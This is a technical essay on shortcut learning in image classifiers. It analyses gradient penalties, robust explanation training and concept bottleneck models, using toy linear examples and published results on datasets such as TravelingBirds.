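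A linear model computes $w_c x_c + w_s x_s$ and predicts +1 if the result is positive. The best weight for each feature is proportional to its mean divided by its variance, so $w_s$ is four times $w_c$. When $y=+1$, the sum $x_c + 4x_s$ has mean 5 and variance $1 + 16 \times 0.25 = 5$. The model is therefore right with probability $\Phi(5/\sqrt5)$, or about 98.7%, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. If the shortcut reverses, so that $x_s$ equals $-y$ plus noise, the mean falls to −3 and accuracy drops to $\Phi(-3/\sqrt5)$, or about 9%.

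*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) analyses a linear model of the same kind, in which even unlimited labelled examples are not enough to distinguish features whose relation to the label stays the same at test time from features whose relation to it changes.

### Removing the weight on the shortcut

Suppose an annotator marks $x_s$ as irrelevant and training penalises its input gradient. In a linear model this gradient is simply $w_s$, whatever the input, so a strong enough penalty removes the shortcut. With $w_s=0$ the accuracy is $\Phi(1)$, about 84%, in training conditions and under reversal. A weaker penalty leaves the weights in some ratio 1 to $r$, and the accuracies are then

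$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1+r}{\sqrt{1+r^2/4}}\right)\ \text{in training conditions,}\qquad \Phi\!\left(\frac{1-r}{\sqrt{1+r^2/4}}\right)\ \text{under reversal.}$$

| Core weight : shortcut weight | Training conditions | Shortcut unrelated to label | Shortcut reversed | Shortcut fixed at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 4 | 98.7% | 53.9% | 9.0% | 84.1% |
| 1 : 1 | 96.3% | 73.2% | 50.0% | 84.1% |
| 1 : 0.25 | 89.3% | 83.2% | 77.2% | 84.1% |
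| 1 : 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |

Removing the shortcut lowers accuracy in training conditions by almost 15 percentage points, so a developer who chose $\lambda$ by ordinary validation accuracy would choose no penalty. In the last column, where the shortcut has a neutral value, all four models score the same, including the one that fails almost completely under reversal.

The penalty also depends on the annotator marking the right features. With a second shortcut of the same quality, the best weights become 1 on the core feature and 4 on each shortcut. Penalising only the first shortcut leaves the core feature and the second shortcut weighted 1 to 4, so reversing the second shortcut still reduces accuracy to 9%. If the mask covers the core feature as well, the model has no useful features left and can only guess.

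Other objectives from the same family behave differently in this example. HINT requires only that the core feature outrank the shortcut. The label loss therefore raises the shortcut's weight to just below the core feature's, and accuracy under reversal is barely above 50%. The sufficiency objective, which trains on the core feature alone, changes nothing if the developer replaces the hidden shortcut with zero. Under cross-entropy, the best weights for the original data are 2 for $x_c$ and 8 for $x_s$, and the best weight for $x_c$ by itself is also 2, so the original model already satisfies the objective. The uncertainty objective removes the shortcut because it requires a score of zero whenever the core feature is hidden, whatever the value of $x_s$, which is possible only if $w_s=0$.

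### Concepts that follow the label

If a concept label $c$ replaces the mask and always agrees with $y$, predicting the concept is the same problem as predicting the label. The concept predictor learns weights of 1 to 4, and the bottleneck passes the predictor's errors on to the label. Accuracy under reversal is again 9%.

In an experiment in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), models had to tell odd digits from even ones. All the odd digits were green in training, and all the even ones were green at test time. Each digit belongs to only one class, so a seven, for instance, was always green in training. Every concept model in the comparison learned the colour shortcut when predicting concepts from the image. When the experimenters replaced the predicted digit with the true one, the best model reached about 90% accuracy, which shows that much of the error arose in predicting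 the concepts.

A concept that is equally common in both classes avoids this problem. Suppose two concepts, $a$ and $b$, are each +1 or −1, and the label is +1 when they agree and −1 when they differ. In place of $x_c$, the input contains $x_a$ and $x_b$, which equal $a$ and $b$ plus noise of variance 1. Half of the examples in each class have $a=+1$, so $x_s$ is uncorrelated with $a$, and a linear predictor of $a$ gives $x_s$ no weight. The same holds for $b$. Each concept prediction is right 84% of the time. The predicted label is right when both concept predictions are right or both are wrong, which happens 73% of the time, with or without a reversal.

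Neither concept predicts the label by itself, since knowing $a$ leaves the label at even odds. Robustness therefore requires a set of concepts that together identify the class. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025) distinguishes concept-complete tasks, which have such a set, from incomplete ones. Giving the label predictor the image as well can make up for missing concepts, but it also lets the predictor use the shortcut again.

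Even a complete set of concepts can leave a model open to shortcuts. The concepts jointly determine the label, so they must jointly correlate with any shortcut that predicts it, and a nonlinear concept predictor can use that correlation. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are both +1, with readings $x_a=1.5$ and $x_b=0.5$, and the reversed shortcut is −1. Linear predictors get both concepts right. The best nonlinear predictors treat the shortcut as strong evidence that the two concepts differ, which outweighs the weaker reading, so they predict $a=+1$ and $b=-1$ and get the label wrong.

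Only experiments can show how much a real network exploits such combinations. Koh and colleagues say that sharing concepts among species reduces the correlation between concept and background, but they don't say the correlation disappears.

### Flat at the training points

The gradient penalty above worked because the model was linear. A neural network's gradient can vary between inputs, and the penalty measures it only at the training points.

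Suppose the score is $x_c + 4S(x_s)$, where the graph of $S$ is a fine staircase that rises at the same overall rate as $x_s$, and every training value of the shortcut lies on a flat step. The gradient with respect to the shortcut is then zero at every training point, and so is the penalty. But moving the shortcut from +1 to −1 still lowers the score by about 8, as it would without any penalty, because $S$ descends all the steps in between. The accuracies remain close to 98.7% and 9%.

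*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) shows a milder version of this in a three-layer network with two inputs. After training with the gradient penalty, the boundary between the classes ran parallel to the irrelevant axis at each training point but curved between these points, so a large change in the irrelevant feature could alter the prediction. Strong weight decay, which penalizes large parameters, straightened the boundary.

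They also analyse the problem with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Its *length scale* says how far an input has to move before the function changes much. Their setting is regression with two inputs, the second of which is irrelevant, and they require the derivative with respect to it to be zero at every training point. If the second input then moves by $\Delta$, the fitted function changes by at least

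$$2\Delta\,\rho\;\Theta\big(x_1^2x_2^6+\Delta\,x_1^2x_2^5\big),$$

where $\rho$ is the expected value of one over the squared length scale and $\Theta$ stands for a quantity of the same order as the expression in brackets. The only way to make this small everywhere is to make $\rho$ small, which means allowing only very smooth functions. The derivation assumes a particular family of Gaussian processes. It also uses an approximation that holds when $\Delta$ is much smaller than the distance from the input to every training point, so it describes a tendency more than a strict guarantee.

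For a two-layer network with zero gradients at the training points, Heo and colleagues find that the possible change in output grows with how far the input moves multiplied by the sum of the squared weights. Weight decay therefore limits this change, but it applies to all the weights, including those the network needs for the core feature.

### Training against changes to the marked feature

If the aim is a model that ignores the marked feature, training can change that feature and require the same answer. Heo and colleagues add the worst loss within a distance $\kappa$ to the ordinary loss:

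$$\sum_n \Big\{\ell\big(f(x^{(n)}),y^{(n)}\big)+\alpha\max_{\|\epsilon\|_\infty\le\kappa}\ell\big(f(x^{(n)}+\epsilon\odot m^{(n)}),y^{(n)}\big)\Big\}$$

The mask $m^{(n)}$ is 1 at irrelevant values and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, so the perturbation $\epsilon$ can change only the irrelevant values, each by at most $\kappa$.

In the two-feature example, suppose the model is trained on the second term alone. For $y=+1$ and a positive $w_s$, the worst perturbation lowers the shortcut by $\kappa$, so the model trains as if the shortcut's mean were $1-\kappa$. The best weights on the other feature and the shortcut are then in the ratio 1 to $4(1-\kappa)$. The shortcut's weight falls to zero once $\kappa$ reaches 1, the distance from the shortcut's mean to the uninformative midpoint. If $\kappa$ is smaller, or the ordinary loss is added back, the model may still give the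 shortcut some weight.

Finding the worst perturbation in a deep network is hard, and Heo and colleagues test three approximations:

- Avg-Ex adds random noise to the marked area and averages the loss.
- PGD-Ex searches for a damaging perturbation by projected gradient descent, a standard way to construct inputs that fool a network. They used seven steps.
- IBP-Ex uses interval bound propagation. It replaces each marked value with a range, computes the range of possible outputs layer by layer, and trains on the worst combination. This covers every allowed perturbation, but the ranges become too wide to be useful in large networks.

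Random noise is the weakest of these. *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2020) shows that in linear models, adding noise to a non-causal feature shifts the learned weight towards the causal feature, and adding noise to the causal feature does the opposite. In the running example, training on copies with extra noise of variance $v$ added to the shortcut gives the causal feature and the shortcut weights in the ratio 1 to $1/(0.25+v)$. The two weights are equal at $v = 0.75$, and the shortcut's weight stays above zero for any finite $v$.

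Adding random noise to irrelevant features during training works less well the more of them there are. Heo and colleagues consider a linear regression in which $D$ irrelevant features all equal the label exactly and one core feature equals the label plus noise of variance $1/K$. Training with random noise of variance 1 on the irrelevant features gives the core feature a weight of $K/(K+D)$. With $K=1$ and 100 irrelevant features, that weight is about 1%. The core feature gets so little weight because the independent noise averages out when the model sums many irrelevant features. An exact worst-case search would avoid this in a linear model, because it would shift all the irrelevant features in the same harmful direction. Heo and colleagues expect approximate searches in deep networks to also work less well when there are many irrelevant features.

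They also prove that, with robust training in the Gaussian-process setting, the output changes by at most $2C\rho\,\Delta_{\max}f_{\max}$. Here $\Delta_{\max}$ is the largest distance along the irrelevant feature from any input to its nearest training point, and $f_{\max}$ is the largest function value. $C$ is the greatest distance, along the irrelevant feature, from any possible input to one on which the model's loss is small, so it measures the gaps in what training covered. Effective robust training makes $C$ small without requiring a smooth function. But the bound assumes that training succeeds, and $C$ is hard to measure for real images.

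The experiments suggest that the gradient penalty and the robust methods complement each other. In one test, half of each image showed a digit and the other half showed a decoy that matched the correct label in training but a different label at test time. Accuracy on the digit each method classified worst was 46% with the gradient penalty, 51% with PGD-Ex and 48% with IBP-Ex. Adding the gradient penalty to either robust method raised it to at least 95%. The measured gradients fit the theory. The penalty almost eliminated sensitivity to the decoy but also reduced sensitivity to the digit, while IBP-Ex preserved sensitivity to the digit but left some sensitivity to the decoy. On skin-lesion images, PGD-Ex took 4.9 times as long as ordinary training. IBP-Ex took 2.2 times as long, about the same as the gradient penalty.

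Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, keep the gradient penalty but extend it beyond the training point. Their method, R4 ("robustly right for the right reasons"), penalises the largest gradient that occurs anywhere within a distance $\epsilon$ in the marked features:

$$\lambda\max_{\|\xi\|\le\epsilon}\big\|m\odot\nabla_x f(x+m\odot\xi)\big\|_2$$

This rules out the staircase within that distance, because the steep parts between the steps now count. If the gradient never exceeds $G$ in the region, the output can change by at most $G\epsilon$, by the mean value theorem. With $G=0.1$ and a move of 2, enough to take the shortcut from +1 to −1, the score can change by at most 0.2. Ghitu and colleagues state a looser bound, $G\epsilon(1+\epsilon/2)$, but their proof assumes that limiting the gradient also limits the second derivative, which is not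 true in general.

As with the worst-case loss, training has to approximate the maximum. Rand-R4 samples perturbations and Adv-R4 searches for a bad one, so both can miss the steepest point. Cert-R4 uses interval arithmetic to compute an upper limit on the maximum, so only it can support a guarantee. The paper's formulas measure how much the gradient changes from its value at the training point, but the objective concerns the gradient's size. Applied as written, the formulas would not penalise the linear model in the running example, because its gradient is the same everywhere.

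Ghitu and colleagues also compare the methods in linear regression with $k$ irrelevant features. The combined weight on these features is at most $\sqrt{k}\,\tau/\epsilon$ for IBP-Ex and $\tau$ for R4, which suggests that R4 copes better with large masks. However, the two limits are not directly comparable, because $\tau$ is the remaining change in output for IBP-Ex and the remaining gradient for R4.

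In experiments on digits with a small label-revealing patch in one corner, Cert-R4 reached 94.7% worst-group accuracy, against 88.1% for IBP-Ex combined with the gradient penalty and 85.4% for the penalty alone. On skin lesions, the sampled version scored highest at 78.2%, against 63.0% for the penalty alone. But Cert-R4's accuracy dropped quickly when the experimenters changed the number of layers, and they report no result for it on the largest network in the comparison.

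In another experiment relevant to the argument about smoothness, they varied the strength of weight decay and the share of training images that had masks. On the digits, the accuracy of the earlier methods depended heavily on weight decay and hardly at all on the number of masks. Masks mattered somewhat more on a harder dataset of skin images with planted patches. Cert-R4 needed no weight decay on the digits and failed only when there were no masks. Much of the apparent benefit of explanation supervision with the older penalties may therefore come from the smoothing that accompanies it.

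### Fewer examples, same shortcut

Another body of theory asks how many labelled examples explanation supervision can save. Koh and colleagues compare an independent bottleneck with an ordinary model in linear regression. The input has $d$ independent, normally distributed values of equal variance. Each of the $k$ concepts is a linear function of the input plus noise of variance $\sigma_C^2$, and the target is a linear function of the concepts plus noise of variance $\sigma_Y^2$. They also assume that the concepts correspond to perpendicular directions of unit length in the input. *Excess error* is the amount by which a model's mean squared error exceeds that of the best possible predictor. As the number of training examples $n$ goes to infinity,

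$$\frac{\text{excess error of the bottleneck}}{\text{excess error of the ordinary model}}\;\le\;\frac{k\,\sigma_Y^2+d\,\sigma_C^2}{d\,(\sigma_C^2+\sigma_Y^2)}.$$

The denominator comes from the ordinary model, which estimates $d$ coefficients from targets that contain both kinds of noise, so its excess error is roughly $d(\sigma_Y^2+\sigma_C^2)/n$. The bottleneck model learns in two steps. The step from input to concepts still involves all $d$ inputs but only the concept noise, which contributes $d\sigma_C^2/n$. The step from concepts to target involves the target noise but has only $k$ coefficients, so it contributes at most $k\sigma_Y^2/n$.

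The bottleneck therefore helps most when there are few concepts and they have little noise. With 1,000 inputs, 10 concepts, a target noise of 1 and a concept noise of 0.1, it has at most 10% of the ordinary model's excess error. Swapping the two noise levels raises the limit to 91%. The comparison somewhat favors the bottleneck, which receives $n$ examples for each of its two steps, while the ordinary model receives $n$ in total. In practice, a sequential bottleneck matched the standard model on knee X-rays with ten clinical concepts using about a quarter of the data, but on bird photographs the standard model did better than the sequential and independent bottlenecks at every training set size.

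The bound assumes that the test data come from the same distribution as the training data, so it does not cover shift. Both excess errors shrink to zero as $n$ grows, and both models approach the same predictor. If one of the inputs is a shortcut for the concepts, that predictor uses it. In the two-feature example with $c=y$, a bottleneck might reach the weights of 1 to 4 with fewer examples, but it would then fail just as badly under reversal.

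Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Explanation Constraints*, give a more general account. Training searches a set $\mathcal H$ of candidate models, and a constraint on explanations, such as a small gradient on the background, excludes some of them. Let $\mathcal H_\tau$ be the models whose average violation of the constraint is at most $\tau$. A model $h$ that meets the constraint on $m$ annotated inputs and otherwise makes the fewest errors on $n$ labelled examples satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

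$$\text{err}(h)\le \text{err}\big(h^*_{\tau-\varepsilon}\big)+2R_n\big(\mathcal H_{\tau+\varepsilon}\big)+2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The first term on the right is the error of the best model that satisfies a slightly stricter constraint. In the second, $R_n$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well some model in the set can fit random labels on $n$ examples. A smaller set has lower complexity, so ruling out bad models takes fewer real labels. The allowance $\varepsilon$ covers the uncertainty from checking the constraint on only $m$ inputs. A strict constraint reduces the second term but may raise the first by excluding good models.

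Two special cases show the size of the effect. For linear models with inputs spread uniformly over a sphere, the constraint keeps the weights within a small angle $\tau$ of a known reference direction. In high dimensions, this multiplies the complexity term by about $\tau$, so an angle of 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) reduces it as much as 100 times as many labelled examples would. For two-layer networks with $q$ hidden units, the constraint keeps the gradient within $\tau$ of a reference network's gradient almost everywhere. The resulting bound is tighter than the standard one when $\tau$ is below $2B/3q$, where $B$ limits the total output weight. Both cases assume a known reference model, which is far more information than a region mask provides, since a mask only identifies which gradients should be small.

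The constraint also has to carry over to inputs without annotations. Pukdee and colleagues point out that it can't if the correct constraint at one input is unrelated to the constraint at another, and that simple constraints are easier to learn than complex ones. If the background gradient also stays small on new inputs from the training distribution, the staircase can be steep only in gaps between training points that the distribution never fills. For instance, no training photograph shows scenery halfway between a forest path and a coffee shop, so the output could change sharply there without violating the constraint.

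As the number of labelled examples grows, the complexity of both sets goes to zero, and so does the advantage of the smaller set. That leaves only the difference in error between the best model overall and the best model that satisfies the constraint. In the two-feature example, the constraint $w_s=0$ excludes the model with 98.7% accuracy and keeps one with 84%. With plenty of labels, the constraint that protects the model against reversal therefore lowers accuracy on the training distribution by almost 15 points.

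## Concept supervision tested under shift

Koh and colleagues built the TravelingBirds dataset to test whether concept labels make a model less dependent on backgrounds. They randomly assigned each of the 200 species its own type of scene and pasted the birds onto matching photographs from Places, a collection sorted by scene type. For the test set they shuffled the assignments, so a robin always seen against the sky in training might appear on a grassy plain. The test is severe because the new scenery was paired with a different species in training.

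| Model | Species error, ordinary photographs | Species error, changed backgrounds | Concept error, ordinary photographs | Concept error, changed backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 17.5% | 62.7% | – | – |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | 48.2% | 3.1% | 6.9% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% | 49.6% | 3.4% | 7.2% |
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 48.2% | 3.4% | 7.2% |

All three bottleneck models beat the standard model by 13 to 15 percentage points on changed backgrounds but did worse than it on ordinary photographs. A developer who compared the models only on ordinary photographs would have picked the standard model, which did worst on changed backgrounds.

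The two pairs of columns come from different training runs, since the models in the ordinary test learned from the original photographs. The difference between them therefore includes any effect of cutting and pasting as well as the effect of misleading backgrounds. A test on plain grey backgrounds would help to separate these effects. The standard model still identified 37% of the birds, against 0.5% for guessing, so it had learned a good deal about birds as well as backgrounds.

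Koh and colleagues attribute the result to species sharing concepts, which weakens the link between a concept and any one type of scene. They kept only attributes that applied to at least ten species, so every concept appears against at least ten types of scene.

Concept supervision makes the shortcut harder to learn but doesn't remove it. In the training set, the scene determines the species, and the species determines all 112 concept labels, so a network that recognised all 200 types of scene could predict every concept perfectly without using the bird. Predicting a species this way requires recognising only one type of scene. Predicting "black bill" requires learning many unrelated types, while the bill itself looks much the same in all of them.

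The concept errors suggest that the bottlenecks learned part of the shortcut. The independent bottleneck learns to predict species from concepts using only the annotated lists, which are the same for both datasets, so its species error must have doubled because its concept predictions got worse. On average, it got about 4 of the 112 concepts wrong in an ordinary photograph and about 8 when the background changed. Many species differ in only a few attributes, so a few extra mistakes can easily change the predicted species.

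The comparison leaves out the multitask model, which learns from the same annotations but predicts concepts and species side by side. That model had the lowest error on ordinary photographs, 16.2%. Without it, the experiment can't show whether the improvement came from the concept labels or from making the model predict species through the concepts.

Koh and colleagues call this a toy experiment. They expect a bottleneck to help when the shortcut correlates more strongly with the label than with the concepts, and they warn that an arbitrary set of concepts may not meet that condition. TravelingBirds meets it by design, because each species appears in one type of scene while each concept appears in many.

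### Later models on the same birds

The highest published accuracy among the models compared here belongs to an energy-based bottleneck. Xu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models*, use three networks that each measure how badly two things fit together. One compares the image $x$ with a candidate label $y$, another compares the image with a candidate list of concepts $c$, and the last compares the concepts with the label. The model's answer is the combination with the lowest total, or energy:

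$$E(x,c,y)=E_{\text{class}}(x,y)+\lambda_c E_{\text{concept}}(x,c)+\lambda_g E_{\text{global}}(c,y)$$

The last term lets one concept affect another. For example, a yellow breast usually goes with a yellow belly, so strong evidence for the breast can correct a doubtful prediction about the belly. On TravelingBirds, this model identified 58.4% of the birds, compared with 50.4% to 51.8% for the three earlier bottlenecks. It predicted 94.5% of individual concepts correctly, compared with about 93% for the others.

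Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that their model is more robust to spurious correlations, but some or all of the gain could come from its image network. They copied the results for the other models from the 2020 paper, which used a different image network, and did not report a standard model built on their own network.

The model also has a direct connection between image and label, which a strict bottleneck lacks. At prediction time, the image-to-label term has 100 times the weight of the term that links concepts to labels, although each term's influence also depends on the scale of its energy. On ordinary photographs, removing the direct connection reduced accuracy from 81.2% to 72.6%. A similar ablation on TravelingBirds would show whether the direct connection helps or hurts when the background changes.

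*Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* compares a wider range of models on the same birds, including several that are more flexible than the original bottleneck. A *concept embedding model*, for example, represents each concept by a vector, typically of 16 numbers, instead of a single score. The network computes one vector for "black bill" and one for "no black bill" from the photograph, then mixes them according to the probability that the bill is black. With 112 concepts, the label predictor receives 1,792 numbers, and each can carry information about the image beyond whether the concept is present.

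Among the earlier models, concept embedding models and a variant trained to make good use of human corrections did best when the test photographs had the same scenery as the training photographs. When the scenery changed and nobody corrected the concepts, the original bottleneck, a probabilistic bottleneck and a hybrid did better than MixCEM, a new embedding model introduced in the same paper. The proposed explanation is that a fixed representation of each concept blocks information unrelated to the concept, while a representation computed for each photograph lets the model exploit the background.

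The results only partly support this. The hybrid adds unlabelled numbers to the concept scores, so it can also bypass the concepts, yet it was among the models that did better than MixCEM. The paper presents the link between flexible embeddings and the shortcut as a hypothesis and does not measure how much each model relied on the background.

The ranking also depended on the concept list. When the models were trained on only 22 of the 112 concepts, MixCEM did best on images with changed backgrounds, with or without human corrections. A strict bottleneck with a short concept list excludes the background, but it also excludes any features of the bird that are not on the list.

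### Information that leaks through the concepts

*Leakage* occurs when concept scores carry information about the label beyond what the named concepts mean, as when the score for "black bill" is slightly higher for cuckoos than for other black-billed birds.

One way to detect leakage is to replace the predicted concepts with the true ones. If the label predictor uses the concepts as named, this should improve its accuracy. Koh and colleagues tried it on knee X-rays with a joint bottleneck that gave the concept labels very little weight. Replacing its predicted concepts with the radiologists' values slightly increased its error, so the label predictor had been using something other than the named concepts.

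Another test is to shorten the concept list. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, cutting the list from 112 concepts to 22 lowered the original bottleneck's accuracy on ordinary bird photographs from 71.0% to 56.5%. The concept embedding model's accuracy fell only from 76.7% to 74.4%. Because its accuracy hardly depended on the number of labelled concepts, much of the information about species must have reached the label predictor through something other than those concepts. Xu and colleagues use the same reasoning to defend their own model, whose accuracy rose gradually as they gave it more concepts.

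In an ordinary test, leakage looks like an advantage, because it makes up for missing concepts. Its cost appears when the images change. In one experiment, *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* sets up to a tenth of the values in each test image to their minimum or maximum, which sprinkles it with bright and dark specks, and then supplies correct concept values:

| Model | Clean images, no corrections | Clean images, all concepts corrected | Noisy images, no corrections | Noisy images, all concepts corrected |
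|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original bottleneck | 71.0% | 98.0% | 14.4% | 98.0% |
| Bottleneck with a direct image-to-label path | 71.8% | 88.1% | 4.3% | 50.3% |

Once every concept is correct, the original bottleneck no longer depends on the image, so the noise makes no difference. The other model still receives information directly from the damaged image, and this information spoils its prediction. The paper calls this *leakage poisoning*.

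A misleading background can affect the model by the same route as specks of noise, although the noise is not itself a shortcut because it predicts nothing in training. On TravelingBirds with the short concept list, the embedding model trained for corrections scored more than 10 percentage points below MixCEM when the backgrounds changed, even with every concept corrected.

MixCEM limits leakage with a gate. It represents each concept by a fixed vector $\bar c_i$ plus a part $r_i(x)$ computed from the photograph:

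$$c_i = \bar c_i + \big(1-H(\hat p_i)\big)\,r_i(x)$$

Here $\hat p_i$ is the predicted probability of the concept, and $H$ is its entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 at a probability of 0.5 and 0 at a probability of 0 or 1. The model discards the image-dependent part when $\hat p_i=0.5$, keeps about 53% of it at 0.9, and keeps about 92% at 0.99.

The gate suits noise, which makes concept predictions uncertain, but it may work less well against shortcuts. A familiar forest path behind the wrong bird could make the model confident about the wrong concepts, and the gate would then stay open. This might be one reason MixCEM did less well than simpler bottlenecks on TravelingBirds with the full list, although the paper does not test the idea.

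Leakage through single scores seems to have done little harm in the 2020 experiment. Only the sequential and joint bottlenecks can learn to use hidden information in the scores, but they did about as well as the independent bottleneck on changed backgrounds. Most of the damage on those backgrounds came from wrong concept predictions, which affect all three.

### Backgrounds on the concept list

The bird attributes describe bills, wings, tails and plumage, but other concept lists include scenery. Animals with Attributes 2, a widely used set of photographs of 50 kinds of animal, has 85 attributes. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* groups them into categories that include colour and fur pattern, but also "general location" and "biome". When the experimenters randomly chose nine attributes for a shorter list, the selection included "plains" as well as "stripes" and "paws".

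A bottleneck trained on the concept "plains" learns to recognise the background and passes its prediction to the label predictor. If zebras in the training set usually stand on plains, the predictor is likely to use that concept to identify them. The bottleneck at least makes this visible, because it lists "plains" among the concepts used for the answer.

The same short list contains "fierce" and "solitary". A single photograph rarely shows either trait, and every animal of the same kind gets the same labels. A network can learn to predict these labels only from other cues, such as the species or the animal's surroundings. Training on these concepts may therefore reward a model for using the background, even though neither concept names it.

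One remedy is to delete the offending concept and retrain the label predictor on the rest. Whether this works depends on what the remaining concept predictors have learned. Both outcomes can occur in the two-feature example from the theory above. Suppose the concept list includes "scenery", which agrees with the label throughout training and which the model predicts from the shortcut $x_s$.

In the favourable case, the other concepts are $a$ and $b$, which determine the label only in combination and are each unrelated to the scenery. A label predictor that receives yes-or-no predictions of all three concepts will rely on "scenery", which gives the right label 97.7% of the time in training but 2.3% under reversal. Deleting "scenery" forces the model to use $a$ and $b$, and its accuracy is then 73% both in training and under reversal.

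In the unfavourable case, the only other concept is $c$, which always agrees with the label. The predictor for $c$ has learned to give the shortcut four times the weight of the core feature, so deleting "scenery" leaves accuracy under reversal at 9%. The fault is now harder to notice because the only concept left in the list looks legitimate.

Removing a concept therefore removes a shortcut that the model represents as that concept. If the shortcut also helps predict the remaining concepts, the concept predictors themselves must be changed, for example by training them on different images or with annotations of where each concept appears.

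### Concepts predicted from the wrong place

Concept labels do not show where in the image a property appears, and giving every photograph of a species the same labels makes this worse. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that such labels are wrong for some photographs, since parts can be hidden and plumage can differ with sex and age. If a bird's head is turned away, the model is still trained to predict its crown colour, which it can do only from other parts of the picture.

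Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, measured how often concept models use the right part of the image. Their concept trustworthiness score (CTS) starts from a Grad-CAM heatmap for a concept present in the image. They centre a square window on the brightest point and count a hit if the window touches the annotated region. For birds, the window must contain the marked location of the part. The test is lenient because the window covers about 16% of the image.

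Many models still did poorly. On bird photographs, a sequential bottleneck scored 56.2% and a concept embedding model 47.2%. In one example, an embedding model correctly predicted that a cat had a leg, but its heatmap peaked on the background.

A heatmap may misrepresent what the model uses, so Yan and colleagues also covered the named part of each object with a plain colour, covered patches of similar size elsewhere on the same object, and compared the effects on the concept score. If the model relies on the named part, covering that part should lower the score more. On photographs of everyday objects, this happened for the embedding model in 51.3% of cases, about as often as expected by chance. Yet the same type of model tended to score images with a concept above images without it, with a mean average precision of 86.8%. Accurate concept predictions are therefore weak evidence that a model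 relies on the named part.

A model can use the wrong part of an image and still work under shift. Inferring a cat's leg from its head works wherever the cat is sitting, but inferring it from a sofa fails when the cat moves outdoors. Neither the heatmap score nor the removal test fully distinguishes these cases, because a heatmap miss can lie on or off the object, and the removed patches all lie on the object.

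### Adding region masks to concept labels

Yan and colleagues propose a remedy, the Evidence-Aligned Concept Bottleneck Model (EA-CBM), which combines concept labels with masks that show where each concept appears. Annotators supply the masks for training only, and the trained model takes only an image as input.

The main version uses a pretrained image network that divides a picture into a 16 by 16 grid and describes each cell $p$ by a list of numbers $F(p)$. Each concept $k$ has a filter $w_k$, which scores every cell, and the concept's overall score is the average over the grid $\Omega$:

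$$e_k(p)=w_k^{\top}F(p)+b_k,\qquad z_k=\frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{p\in\Omega}e_k(p)$$

A linear classifier then computes the label from the concept scores. Each concept score is an average of the cell scores, so the map shows exactly how much each cell contributed to it.

Training adds three losses to the usual ones for concepts and labels. One, *region–filter matching*, averages the features inside a concept's annotated region and requires the average to resemble that concept's filter more than any other concept's. For example, the features around a bird's eye should match the filter for eye colour better than the one for tail shape. Another, *spatial grounding*, combines attribution alignment with an attribution penalty. It rewards positive scores inside the region and discourages them outside, weighting the two areas equally whatever their sizes.

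The third loss, *matched perturbation*, works on the model's behaviour. The method replaces the annotated region with a blurred and noisy fill, then does the same to other parts of the object as controls. If $\Delta_{\text{tar}}$ is the change in the concept score after altering the target and $\Delta_{\text{ctrl}}$ the change after altering a control, the main term is

$$\log\!\big(1+e^{\,0.25-(\Delta_{\text{ctrl}}-\Delta_{\text{tar}})}\big).$$

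If blurring the eye lowers the score for "red eye" by 2 and blurring a patch of wing lowers it by 0.1, the term is about 0.18. If both alterations lower the score by 2, the term rises to about 0.83. Two further terms push the score to fall when the target changes and to stay the same when a control changes.

EA-CBM improved localisation on six datasets with annotated regions, beating the best of twelve other concept models on CTS by 8.6 to 42.2 percentage points. The largest gap was on birds, where it scored 98.4% and the best alternative scored 56.2%. For regions that cover less than 1% of the image, it scored 83.8%, compared with 38.8% to 52.1% for three of the strongest alternatives. Part of this advantage is expected, because CTS is computed from the same maps that spatial grounding trains.

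When Yan and colleagues removed all three region losses and kept the architecture, CTS fell by 35.1 to 80.6 points. Label accuracy changed by at most 1.6 points, and on four of the six datasets it stayed the same or rose slightly. The results for birds show how differently the losses act:

| Region losses used | Heatmap peak near the right part (CTS) | Removing the right part lowers the score more than removing a control | Species accuracy |
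|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8% | 66.3% | 86.2% |
| Matching and grounding | 98.2% | 66.6% | 86.1% |
| Perturbation only | 23.5% | 95.2% | 86.5% |
| All three | 98.4% | 96.1% | 85.9% |

The matching and grounding losses moved the heatmaps almost entirely onto the right parts, but hardly changed how often the concept score depended more on the right part than on a control. The perturbation loss did the reverse. Matching and grounding therefore improved plausibility but left the model's behaviour much the same.

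A filter can take its evidence from the right cell and still respond to something elsewhere in the image, because the image network's layers mix information between cells. The numbers for the cell over a bird's eye may also describe the tail or the trees. In another test, Yan and colleagues froze the whole image network and trained only the later parts of the model. CTS stayed within 3.9 points of the full version on every dataset, so most of the improvement in the maps didn't require changing how the network represents the image.

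The method needs few masks. When all training images had concept labels but only 5% had masks, CTS was 28.9 to 64.6 points higher than in the version without region losses. For birds, masks on 200 photographs gave a CTS of 81.7%. Yan and colleagues then restricted the concept labels to the same 5% of images, leaving the others with only a class label. CTS was still between 67.9% and 99.8%, above the best fully supervised alternative on all six datasets, and label accuracy stayed within 1.6 points of the fully annotated version.

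The concept predictions declined more. Their mean average precision fell from 81.5% to 47.2% on photographs of historic buildings, where 5% meant 53 images, and from 32.0% to 23.0% on birds. A few annotated images taught the model where to find a concept, but not how to tell reliably whether it was present.

Yan and colleagues did not test EA-CBM under shift, so its effect on shortcut reliance is unknown. Accuracy on ordinary test images was unchanged, which could mean that the original model made little use of shortcuts, or that the new one still uses them.

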